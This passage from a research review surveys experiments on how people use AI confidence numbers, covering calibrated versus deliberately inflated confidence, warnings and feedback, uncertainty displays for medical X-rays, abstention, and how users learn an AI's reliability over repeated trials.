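Li, Yang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with another 126 people. Before the practice photos, they told each person whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave feedback after every practice photo and an overall score at the end of practice.

Now about 75% of the people with a miscalibrated AI recognized the problem. But their results hardly improved:

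| AI's average confidence | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, with warning | 174 | 86 | 7.0 points |
| 70%, told it was calibrated | 241 | 83 | 12.5 points |
| 80%, with warning | 173 | 72 | 8.0 points |

With the overconfident AI, the warning and feedback halved the number of right answers that people changed to wrong ones, from 145 to 72. But people also corrected fewer errors, 173 instead of 236. The net improvement of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance.

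People seem to have treated a fault in the confidence numbers as a fault in the answers. They rated their trust in the overconfident AI's answers at 4.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment, although the AI was just as accurate. The wording of the warning may have contributed, because its example was an AI that shows 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the one in the experiment.

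A better warning might read, "Answers this AI marks as 80% confident are right about 70% of the time." But a developer who knows that could display 70% instead.

### When calibrated numbers add little

Other experiments found that calibrated numbers helped less, or not at all. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had checked that the AI's confidence was calibrated, and they showed it to half of the participants in the form "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one".

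People who saw the AI's confidence switched to its answer more often when that confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see it relied on the AI about equally for all cases. But seeing the confidence didn't make people's final answers more accurate.

The AI was right on 75% of these cases and people on 65%. When the AI was confident, people usually agreed with it already, so there were few errors to correct. When it was unsure, people found the cases hard too and did no better. Since people were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, they would have done best to follow it every time, regardless of its confidence number.

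Zhang and colleagues also told some participants that they had a fact the AI lacked, the marital status of the person in each case. This made no clear difference. Removing that fact lowered the AI's accuracy on its standard test only from 84% to 83%, so having it gave participants little advantage.

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) found a small benefit from showing people an AI's uncertainty. In the first experiment, 445 people predicted incomes, loan risks or students' results. People did much better with the AI's prediction than without it, and slightly better still when they also saw its uncertainty, though this second improvement was barely statistically significant. The researchers had also checked the quality of the uncertainty estimates against the right answers before showing them, so a system in ordinary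 use might have worse estimates.

People and the AI had the same information in this study too. Only 2 of 150 people were more accurate than the AI when they saw its prediction alone, and 7 of 148 were when they also saw its uncertainty. A second experiment with 600 people compared four ways of displaying uncertainty and found no clear difference in accuracy.

### When overstated confidence helps

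*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) reports a result that seems to contradict the city-photo experiment. Participants identified the period of a painting, the city in a photo, sarcasm in a comment or a person's income level. They marked their first answer on a sliding scale, saw the AI's position on the same scale and could then move their marker.

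People used the advice too little. On the paintings, they were right 64% of the time alone and 76% of the time with advice from an AI that was right 90% of the time. That is less than half the improvement they would have got by following every suggestion. Across the four tasks, they changed their response after advice only about half the time.

The researchers trained a model of this behaviour and used it to find a new confidence scale that would lead to better final answers. This scale made the AI look more confident than it was. In a test with 100 people in the UK, the altered numbers raised final accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities, compared with the original numbers. The combined US and UK results showed a clear improvement.

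The altered numbers didn't need to show which answers were doubtful. In a smaller test on paintings, some people saw an AI that always placed its marker 95% of the way from the middle of the scale to one end. After adjustment for people's first answers, accuracy rose by 29.1 points with this constant marker, 28.5 with the altered numbers and 19.0 with the original ones. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the first two results are effectively tied. The benefit seems to have come from persuading people to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were.

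### Why the results differ

| Study | AI's accuracy | People's accuracy alone | Feedback after each answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Yang and colleagues, first experiment | 70% | 65% | No | Numbers that matched accuracy worked best |
| Zhang and colleagues | 75% | 65% | Yes | Calibrated numbers didn't improve accuracy |
| Marusich and colleagues, first experiment | 76–88% | Below the AI's | Yes | Calibrated numbers helped slightly |
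| Vodrahalli and colleagues | 78–90% | 64–73% | No | Overstated numbers worked best |

The gap in accuracy between the AI and the person explains much of the difference between the first and last rows. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the AI's errors are independent of the person's. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 64%, the AI is right in 84% of their disagreements, so almost anything that moves the person towards its answer helps. If the AI is right 70% of the time and the person 65%, the AI is right in only 56% of their disagreements. Moving the person towards its answer then does nearly as much harm as good, so the person needs to know which answers to accept.

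The simulations by Vodrahalli and colleagues show the same pattern. Their altered confidence numbers raised final accuracy by 3.1 points when the AI was right 85% of the time, but by only 0.7 points when it was right 75% of the time.

Calibrated numbers should help most when the person knows things the AI doesn't. A doctor who has examined a patient may be right in just the cases where a program that had only the X-ray gives a low confidence number, so the doctor can use that number to decide when to rely on the examination. Similarly, a parent can check a chatbot's answer against the medicine leaflet, which doesn't depend on the chatbot. These four studies measured only whether people chose well between two answers, so they probably understate the value of a number that prompts someone to check.

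The results also depend on how much people discount advice. People who demand too much confidence from an AI before they follow it will sometimes make better decisions if its stated confidence is too high. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants discounted the AI's advice more when they were already confident. Each one-point rise in their initial confidence cut the odds of accepting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answers, although the researchers had told them that the AI was about 76% accurate.

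People who are shown the right answer after every question can learn how often the AI is right without looking at its confidence. Without this feedback, the confidence number influences them more. Feedback should therefore reduce both the harm from a miscalibrated number and the benefit from a deliberately overstated one, although none of these studies tested that by changing the feedback alone. The section on teaching covers *Learning to Trust* (2026), which examined whether people can learn from experience to correct misleading numbers.

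### Quiz players mostly ignored the number

People may also have better clues than the confidence number. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with 16 AI systems. On some questions, the human players agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers with confidence numbers and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

The question writers had aimed for questions that neither humans nor AIs could easily answer alone. The humans' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, slightly more than the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better of their two AI answers. So these teams gained from combining different knowledge.

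But they did it with little help from the confidence numbers, which only weakly predicted whether a team would switch. One of the researchers watched recordings and noted what teams relied on when they revised an answer. They relied on agreement among the AIs in 54.8% of decisions, on their own knowledge in 35.0% and on confidence numbers in 2.2%. When teams relied on the confidence numbers, they were right only 52.3% of the time.

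The players had good reason to ignore the AIs' confidence numbers. On a question about the element midway between boron and fluorine, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other answered nitrogen, which is correct, with 87%. Even if a developer has tested each system's numbers separately, a user can't compare them unless 90% means the same thing for both. The numbers in this study were poor guides when humans and AIs disagreed, so we can't tell from it whether players would have ignored better ones.

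Agreement could mislead teams too. When one AI agreed with the humans' wrong answer and the other AI gave the correct one, the humans failed to switch to the correct answer 64.5% of the time.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows how much the quality of a warning matters. In the study, 210 people watched recordings of a puzzle game in which an AI had to place the piece that a human partner described. Those who saw only the AI's usual messages accepted 78% of its wrong moves.

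In another version, the researchers added an exact description of the chosen piece to every message and an expression of doubt to messages about wrong moves. Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36%, while people still accepted 74% of correct ones. But the researchers knew which moves were wrong. When they placed the doubts according to the model's uncertainty, which was barely better than chance at identifying wrong moves (AUROC of about 0.55), the warnings could do more harm than good, because misplaced warnings make people reject good advice without protecting them from bad advice.

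### When any answer replaces "I don't know"

People may not discount AI advice when they have no answer of their own. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon, and let people decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong.

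In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

People would have been better off without the AI. In the groups with no money at stake, people without AI were right 27.5% of the time, compared with 9.2% for those with access. Some people with access must therefore have given up right answers or missed ones they could have found. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with access were also much surer of their answers, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30 for those without.

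The researchers also paid people 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. People then asked the AI less often and got more answers right, but in the three experiments with payments, those with AI still declined only 2% to 8% of the questions, compared with 21% to 41% for those without it. The effect didn't depend on whether people had to ask for the AI's answer or saw it automatically.

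These experiments don't show how often real AI advice misleads people, because the researchers chose questions that would produce errors. The effect might be smaller for someone who has watched an AI succeed and fail on similar questions.

In the painting experiment, Vodrahalli and colleagues made people commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, and people then gave the AI's answer too little weight. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't ask for a first answer, and many people had none to defend. A developer can't assume that users generally discount advice and need encouragement to follow it. The same person might distrust an AI on a familiar subject and accept almost anything on an unfamiliar one.

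None of the five experiments varied a confidence number, so we don't know whether "5% confident" would have led more people to answer "I don't know". A 30% label had a weak effect in Warren's experiment, which suggests that a 5% label might not have changed many people's answers. If an answer is very unlikely to be right, withholding it may protect users better than showing it with a low number.

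### Should developers tune the numbers to get better decisions?

Some researchers argue that confidence numbers should be adjusted to produce good decisions, even if the adjusted numbers are no longer true. A hospital wants patients to get the right diagnosis. If doctors make fewer mistakes when a confidence of 80% is shown as 90%, insisting on showing 80% seems to put accurate numbers ahead of correct diagnoses.

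A subtler version holds that people distort the numbers themselves, so altered numbers may give them more accurate beliefs. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, used a formula from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make decisions under risk. It describes the weight w(p) that people give to a stated probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

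With γ = 0.71, a value fitted to people in the US, the formula predicts that people weigh a stated 90% as if it were 79%, and a stated 10% as if it were 17%. Nizri and colleagues therefore applied roughly the reverse of this formula to calibrated probabilities, so users see a number above 90% when the true probability is 80%.

In one experiment, 150 people decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast, and 175 decided whether to approve loans. Ordinary recalibration had cut the model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but it had no clear effect on trust or on the correlation between the model's predictions and people's actions. Adding a correction based on prospect theory raised that correlation in both tasks, although trust stayed the same.

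This is weaker support for tuning than it seems, because a higher correlation with the predictions doesn't mean better decisions. Correlation also stays the same if someone is too cautious by the same amount every time, so calibration could have had a real benefit that this measure didn't detect.

The best evidence for tuning therefore still comes from Vodrahalli and colleagues, who measured accuracy. They agree that their altered numbers can mislead users and say the method isn't suitable for practical use yet. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) extends the idea to people's calibration of their own judgements.

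One objection is that inflating the numbers is dishonest. A user who reads "95%" will reasonably think that about 95 in 100 such answers are right, and may use the number in ways the developer didn't plan for. If the developer shows 95% when the true figure is 85%, so that users will follow the AI more often, someone who uses the checking rule from the previous section will skip some checks worth making. The user might also compare the inflated number with an accurate one from another system and choose the worse system.

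Li, Yang and colleagues add that whoever adjusts the numbers may have their own interests. A company that sells loans could use the same method to make customers who can't detect a 10-point exaggeration accept more of its advice.

Tuned numbers can also fail when the users change. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of a certain kind of question, but the developer displays 80%. One user, who would be right 65% of the time alone, lets the AI answer only if its number is at least 10 points higher than that. This user would reject the AI at 70% but accepts it at 80%, which raises their accuracy by 5 points. Another user, who would be right 75% of the time alone, takes the number at face value. This user also lets the AI answer because of the inflated number, which lowers their accuracy by 5 points.

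Changing the task can have the same effect. Overstated confidence helped people identify cities when the AI was right 87% of the time, but hurt them in the experiment where it was right 70% of the time. Users may also adapt. If they learn that the AI is right only 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, they will start to discount its numbers, and the developer will have to exaggerate more to influence them as much. Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't study how people's behaviour changes over time.

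The argument for tuning does show that good calibration isn't enough and that developers should also test what users do with the numbers. But if users give a good AI too little weight, the developer can tell them how its accuracy compares with most people's: "On photos like this, the AI is right 87% of the time and most people are right 71% of the time." That gives users a reason to follow the AI without misstating its confidence. None of these studies tested such a message against an overstated number.

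### True numbers that take the user into account

There is also a way to fit the numbers to the user and keep them true. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) shows that even perfectly calibrated numbers can be hard for a rational person to use, because the best policy may be to trust some lower numbers more than higher ones. In this made-up example, the user is sure of their own answer half the time at each confidence level:

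| AI's confidence | AI is right when the user is unsure | AI is right when the user is sure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| 80% | 70% | 90% | 80% |

The 70% and 80% confidence numbers are both calibrated, but when the user is unsure, the answers marked 70% are better than those marked 80%, which users are unlikely to expect.

The paper's solution is to calibrate the AI's numbers within groups based on the user's confidence in their own answer, a method called multicalibration. In the example, the AI would show an unsure user 90% and 70% instead of 70% and 80%. Every number would still match the share of answers that are right. For that user, a higher number would again mean an answer is more likely to be right.

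In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), 703 people played an online card game with an AI whose confidence aligned with their own to varying degrees. People made better decisions when the alignment was closer, and adjusting the AI's numbers by multicalibration improved both the alignment and the decisions. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that, with perfect alignment, the best way to use the AI can be learned more efficiently.

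The system would have to ask users for their own answer and how sure they are of it before showing the AI's answer. That is practical for a radiologist who reads hundreds of images, and answering first gives them something to compare with the AI's answer. It is less practical for a parent who has no idea what dose of a fever medicine to give.

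## How should the sources of confidence be shown to users?

The earlier X-ray example had three possible reasons for the program's 60% chance of pneumonia. The reason affects how far a doctor can trust the number as well as what to do next:

| Why the program is unsure | How far to trust the 60% | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence in the image is ambiguous | It can be accurate | Comparing the possible diagnoses and gathering more facts |
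| The program trained on few similar cases | It is a rough guess | Another expert or source |
| The situation is new | No test supports it | Setting the number aside until someone has tested the program there |

The 60% in the first row already reflects the ambiguity. If tests included many similar images and about 60% of them showed pneumonia, only new information can improve on that number.

### What prescribers say they want

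LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 US clinicians who prescribe medicines how an AI should hand a case over to them when its confidence is low. Proposals to let AI prescribe on its own, which a later section covers, prompted the survey. In one scenario, the AI was unsure because several drugs were defensible and the evidence didn't clearly favour one. In the other, its training data contained few patients like this one. The clinicians chose what the screen should show:

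| Preferred display | Several defensible drugs | Few similar patients |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with relative confidence | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Patient data only, with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |
| Another answer | 13.7% | 16.2% |

About 60% of the clinicians said that the two scenarios required fundamentally different approaches, and 23% would have approached both in the same way.

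LaRocco and colleagues argue that a list of options is useful in the first scenario because it rests on real evidence. They say that in the second, the AI has no sound basis for a recommendation, and showing one anyway risks automation bias. Many clinicians seem to have disagreed about the second scenario. More than a third still wanted to see the options, perhaps because a list can remind them of a drug they hadn't considered, and some wrote that they wanted both displays.

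These are stated preferences, and most of the clinicians came from one university hospital system. The scenarios also included the reason the AI was unsure, which a real system would have to work out and could get wrong. No scenario covered a new situation, such as a clinic with very different patients.

### Does a second number help?

A second number could show how well the AI does on cases like the current one. Behzad and colleagues tested this with 272 people, who judged whether each of 40 individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. The participants learned the right answer each time. The AI was right on 80% of the cases.

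Some participants saw the AI's ordinary confidence number. Others saw its overall accuracy and its accuracy on "similar individuals". To calculate the accuracy on similar individuals, the researchers used a decision tree to sort people into small groups, then found the share of each group that the AI had classified correctly.

| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
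| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence number | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar individuals | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did clearly better than people without AI, and the difference between those two could easily be due to chance. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the figures were low for half of the AI's errors and high for the other half. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, these two groups followed the AI's wrong predictions less often when the figure was low, but more often when it was high.

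This experiment can't show whether the two figures work better together, because no group saw both and the researchers had picked cases in which both figures were above 80% or both were below it. Accuracy on similar cases can be low because the AI has seen few such people or because such people are hard to classify, so users can't judge the AI's familiarity with a case from that figure alone. Developers should also calculate this accuracy from cases outside the training data, since this AI was right on 90% of the people in its training data but only 80% of others.

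In *Why not both?* (2025), researchers in Edinburgh gave four groups of people increasing amounts of information about an AI's predictions. The 112 participants (the abstract gives 120) judged whether someone earned more than $100,000, first alone and then with the AI, which was right on 75% of the chosen cases. The first group saw only the AI's prediction, and the second also saw its probability. The third saw both, plus the AI's recall for each income class, which is the share of people in that class it classifies correctly. The fourth saw all of this and a chart of how much each feature, such as age or education, had influenced the prediction.

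Adding the probability raised people's accuracy above the AI's 75%. The extra information didn't raise it further, but it did change people's decisions. When they were unsure and the AI was confident, people who saw the recall figures switched to a prediction of "less than $100,000" 89% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the probability. They switched to "more than $100,000" less often (41% compared with 57%), because the AI's recall for high earners was poor. These percentages come from small numbers of decisions.

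Recall is also easy to misread. Imagine that an AI classifies 1,000 people, of whom 800 earn less than $100,000 and 200 earn more. It correctly classifies 760 of the low earners and 100 of the high earners, so its recall for high earners is 50%. It predicts "more" for 140 people, and 100 of those predictions (71%) are right. A user who takes the 50% as the chance that a "more" prediction is right will trust that prediction too little. If a display includes a second number, it should be the one the user needs, which here is how often predictions like this one are right.

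The feature chart helped people understand the model. When asked which feature had mattered most in a particular case, 64% of the people who saw the chart answered correctly, and nobody in the other groups did. But they were no better at detecting the AI's errors. When both they and the AI were confident at the start, their accuracy fell after they saw the AI's advice. The researchers suggest this could be because they had too much information or relied too much on the AI.

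### Explaining the confidence

Another approach is to show users what would change the number. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts with 91.5% confidence that a divorced or widowed person earns less than $50,000. If the same person were married, the model would make the same prediction with 43.6% confidence.

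This kind of explanation, which concerns feature evidence, could help a doctor decide what to check. Suppose a program reports 60% confidence that a patient has pneumonia, but would report 85% if the patient's heart were not enlarged. The doctor might then look more closely at the heart. But the explanation describes only the model, so if the model gives heart size too much weight, the explanation will too.

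Le and colleagues tested the method with 180 people, half on predicting incomes and half on predicting which employees would leave a company. Participants picked which of three people the model would be most confident about. Those who saw the explanations, as a table or a graph, did better and trusted the model more than the comparison group. But the comparison group saw no confidence scores, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing example scores. The study didn't test whether people made better decisions.

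The example also shows why a display needs to define its number. The model's "confidence" here is the gap between the probabilities of the two answers. A confidence of 43.6% therefore means that, according to the model, there is a 72% chance that the person earns less than $50,000. A user who reads 43.6% as the chance that the prediction is right will think it is probably wrong.

Explanations in words have had little effect on decisions. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check, each with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two source documents. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which pointed out where the claim and the documents agreed or conflicted. This is the same experiment described earlier from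 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

People used the AI's verdict 52% of the time with the uncertainty explanation, 58% with the verdict explanation and 54% with neither, and these differences could be due to chance. Neither explanation clearly changed how well people separated right verdicts from wrong ones, how confident they were or how much they trusted the system. People still rated both kinds as more helpful than no explanation. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), which introduced the method behind the uncertainty explanations, people judged the quality of the explanations but didn't have to decide whether to use a verdict. High ratings in a test like that are weak evidence that an explanation will improve decisions.

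One participant understandably found some of the uncertainty explanations "very contradictory and confused". The explanation for a claim about windmills listed a headline as a reason for more certainty and a phrase quoted in that headline as a reason for less. The certainty that the claim was false was 31%. The researchers had calculated this number from entropy, so it wasn't the chance of being right, but on a true-or-false question it would normally mean that the claim was probably true.

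Participants said they used the source documents in 68% of their decisions and the AI's certainty in 31%. They could open the two documents for each claim on the same screen, and 64% opened both for every claim, whereas few people in earlier studies clicked on links to sources. But explanations partly replaced reading the documents. Among participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% of those who saw the uncertainty explanation.

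### Has anyone tested separate signals?

No published experiment seems to have compared the decisions of people shown separate signals for familiarity, evidence and novelty with the decisions of people shown a single confidence number.

The closest study is *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), in which 418 people in the UK saw an AI's results for 15 skin images. Each result had a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a map of the image areas that influenced that score, and a "reliability score" for how closely the image resembled the training data. The two scores sometimes conflicted. For example, one image had a melanoma score of 98 but a reliability score of 11.

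Everyone saw the same panel, so the experiment can't show whether the reliability score helped. The researchers varied the introduction. Some people saw example results, and one group also learned that rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the scores. Only that last introduction detectably changed how people judged individual cases, and the effect was inconsistent. People's judgements also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but they were never told the right diagnoses, so they had little to learn from.

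The panel gave people no rule for combining the two scores, so it would be useful to know whether a reliability score of 11 made them doubt a melanoma score of 98. The analysis didn't compare cases where the scores conflicted with cases where they didn't, but the data are public, so another researcher could.

Research on novel cases has mostly varied the cases rather than what users see. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) compared people's performance on cases that did and didn't resemble the training data. It also tested interactive explanations, which made the AI seem more useful but did little to improve performance and may have reinforced people's biases.

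### A display for the X-ray

Without a direct test, any design is partly a guess. A reasonable one uses a tested number to answer "How likely is this?" and the sources to answer "What should I do next?" For the ambiguous X-ray, it might look like this:

> Pneumonia: about 60% likely. Of 200 test images with this rating, 118 showed pneumonia.
>
> Situation: same scanner and type of clinic as in the tests.
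>
> Similar training cases: many.
>
> Evidence in this image: mixed, because the cloudy patch could also be fluid from heart failure. The 60% already allows for this.
>
> Suggested next step: a blood test for heart failure.

The sentence "The 60% already allows for this" is there to prevent double counting. Without it, a doctor might see "mixed", lower the 60% to 40% and make a calibrated number worse.

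The order of the lines matters because each measure depends on the ones above it. If the scanner is new, the program's measures of familiarity and evidence may be wrong too. If the program has seen few similar cases, it can't judge reliably whether the evidence is mixed. The display should therefore change with the source:

| | Ambiguous image | Uncommon form of pneumonia | New scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
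| Number | About 60% | Between 40% and 80% (12 of 20 similar test images) | None, because nobody has tested this scanner |
| Situation | As tested | As tested | New |
| Similar training cases | Many | Few | Can't tell |
| Evidence | Mixed | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Next step | Blood test for heart failure | Ask a lung specialist | Read the image without the program and report the scanner for testing |

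The range in the second column is wide because the margin of error for 20 images is about 21 points. This column also addresses part of the clinicians' disagreement in the survey, because the doctor still sees the program's answer but also sees how little testing supports it.

Real cases often have more than one problem, as LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge. In those cases, the display can suggest the step for the first problem from the top. An ambiguous image from a new scanner gets the third column, because a precise comparison of diagnoses is of little use if the program may be misreading the image.

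### Would something simpler work better?

The strongest alternative to the three lines is a single tested number. In both income experiments, people who saw the ordinary confidence number did about as well as those who got more information. A single number is also enough when the user should do the same thing whatever the source of the uncertainty. For example, a parent who asks about a fever medicine should check the leaflet or call a pharmacist whether the chatbot is unsure because of the child's details or because the medicine is rare. The three lines are mainly for people who can order a test, call a specialist or stop using the system.

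Another option is abstention, which means giving no answer when confidence is low. This protects users from a bad suggestion. In the survey, 67% of the clinicians said they wouldn't permit AI to prescribe on its own unless it stopped and passed low-confidence cases to a clinician. Only 5% thought the AI company should be mainly responsible for setting the confidence threshold.

Abstention can mislead people too. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an AI withheld some of its predictions while clinicians decided on diagnoses and treatments. This partly offset the harm from inaccurate AI, but clinicians missed more conditions and undertreated more often than when they worked without AI, possibly because they took a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent. The problem appeared only among clinicians who were new to AI. A display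 that withholds an answer should therefore show "Pneumonia: not assessed" instead of a blank.

The system also has to abstain in the right cases. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested language models on psychiatric cases and told them they could decline to diagnose. Most models still gave a diagnosis in more than 60% of the cases that experts considered to have too little information. One model, Mistral-3.1-24B, did this less often, but it also declined in almost 60% of the cases that did have enough information.

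A third option is to highlight the uncertain parts of an answer, such as the dose in a paragraph about a medicine, to help users decide what to check. The evidence for this is discouraging. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty cues at three levels: single tokens, relations within the answer, and the whole answer. Cues on tokens made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting errors, perhaps because they assumed the unmarked words had been checked. People who saw cues on relations didn't agree with the AI more often, but they clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, perhaps because they treated the cues as a substitute for checking.

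The three-line display could have the same effect. A doctor who reads "same scanner, many similar cases" may feel that somebody has already examined the image. Naming a next step may reduce this risk by pointing the doctor to evidence outside the program. For chatbots, the fact-checking experiment suggests showing the relevant part of the source on the same screen as the answer.

Vague doubt isn't a good substitute for any of these. Poelitz and colleagues cite research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate.

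### Too much information and false precision

Some researchers want displays to show more kinds of uncertainty. Marusich, Files and colleagues argue in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts* that the categories of model uncertainty and data uncertainty may be too broad to help with a decision. They describe eight categories of imperfect information, including incomplete, inconsistent and imprecise information. Incomplete data do suggest a different action from conflicting data. But this position paper doesn't test whether people can use so many categories.

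Even experts can struggle with much simpler displays. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of staffing needs with nurses and shift planners. The forecasts came with 95% prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. Participants often misinterpreted the intervals and became less confident in their decisions. They generally liked the explanations that came with the system's scheduling advice, but the explanations didn't significantly change whether they accepted the advice.

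Showing a source line only when there is a problem can avoid overload, but users may read a missing line as "no problem" even if the system never checked. A short line that always appears, such as "Scanner: tested", prevents this misreading and adds little to read.

The source lines should use words, not percentages. If a display showed "familiarity 90%, evidence 60%, situation 95%", some users would probably multiply the numbers and conclude that the answer had a 51% chance of being right. Others might take the average, 82%. Both results would be meaningless, because familiarity and novelty scores aren't probabilities of being right.

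A developer could instead test how often the program is right for each combination of sources, but that takes a lot of data. Three sources with two levels each give eight combinations, and dividing each combination into five confidence levels makes 40 groups. Each group needs 200 to 400 graded images for a margin of about 5 points, so the whole test needs 8,000 to 16,000 images. Few developers will have enough images for the rare combinations, so most of the 40 numbers would look more precise than they are. One tested number and three rough labels are easier to support with the data a developer is likely to have.

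### When a wrong label is worse than none

A label that sends a doctor to the wrong next step can do more harm than a plain 60%.

Here is a made-up example. Of 100 uncertain X-rays, 70 are ambiguous and 30 are unfamiliar to the program. The doctor has time for one next step per patient:

| Next step | Ambiguous cases settled | Unfamiliar cases settled |
|---|---|---|
| Blood test | 80% | 20% |
| Specialist | 40% | 80% |

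Without labels, the best policy is a blood test for everyone, which settles 62 cases. With perfect labels, the doctor orders blood tests for the ambiguous cases and sends the unfamiliar ones to a specialist, which settles 80. If the labels are right for 80% of each kind of case, the total is about 71. If they are right for only 60%, the total falls to about 62, the same as without labels. Below that accuracy, the doctor would do better to ignore them.

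A developer can calculate the break-even point for a real clinic before adding labels, and the display should leave out any label that falls short of it. The line about the situation will often be the easiest to get right, because the system can check the scanner's model against a list of tested scanners. The measures of familiarity and evidence overlap more, so their labels are more likely to be wrong.

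The display as a whole also needs a trial with doctors. One group should see the tested number alone, a second the number with general advice ("consider other diagnoses, ask a colleague or check the scanner"), and a third the number with source labels and a specific next step. Without the second group, the researchers couldn't tell whether the labels helped or whether any reminder would have done the same. The labels should come from the real system, including its mistakes, because warnings that researchers place by hand can work much better than a model's own. The researchers should measure which next step the doctors choose and whether the final diagnosis is right, not just whether the doctors found the display helpful.

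## Does teaching change how people use confidence numbers?

Someone can know that a confidence number is misleading and still use it badly. In the city-photo experiment, about three-quarters of the people using a miscalibrated AI recognized the problem after a warning and ten practice photos, but their final answers hardly improved. Other researchers have tried longer practice with feedback, courses beforehand, and cues beside the AI's answer.

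### Fifty rounds with feedback

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers asked 200 people to judge an AI by its confidence numbers alone. In each round, people watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most common, with a confidence number rounded to the nearest 10%. They said whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The session had 50 rounds and took about nine minutes.

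The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so nobody could check the AI by looking harder. People could do well only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its results. The AI was right half the time for everyone, but some people saw confidence numbers that were too high, some saw numbers that were too low, and some saw reversed numbers, where higher confidence meant a lower chance of being right.

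| AI's confidence numbers | Judgements right, first 10 rounds | Judgements right, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People using the overconfident AI at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten rounds, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones.

Reversed numbers were much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people were right in no more than 60% of the last 20 rounds, the study's cutoff for failing to learn. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15% failed.

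### How people adjust the number

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of what people believe about each answer:

log-odds(v) = b + w × log-odds(c)

Here c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. The line describes a person's beliefs, but it is the same kind of straight line that testers fit to a system's results to find its calibration slope and intercept.

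The first parameter, b, is baseline trust. When the stated confidence c is 50%, its log-odds are zero, so v depends on b alone. People started with an average b of 0.60, so they treated a stated 50% as about 65%.

The second parameter, w, measures how strongly a person's trust responds to the confidence number. Someone with a w of 1 and a b of 0 trusts the AI exactly as much as the number indicates. Someone with a w of 0 ignores the numbers, and someone with a negative w trusts the AI less as its confidence rises. The average w at the start was 0.69. Combined with the high baseline trust, this led people to treat a stated 10% as about 29%.

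After each round, both parameters change in proportion to how wrong the person's belief was:

error = result − v

new b = b + rate × error

new w = w + rate × error × log-odds(c)

The result is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The model has separate learning rates for b and w, and for rounds the AI got right and rounds it got wrong.

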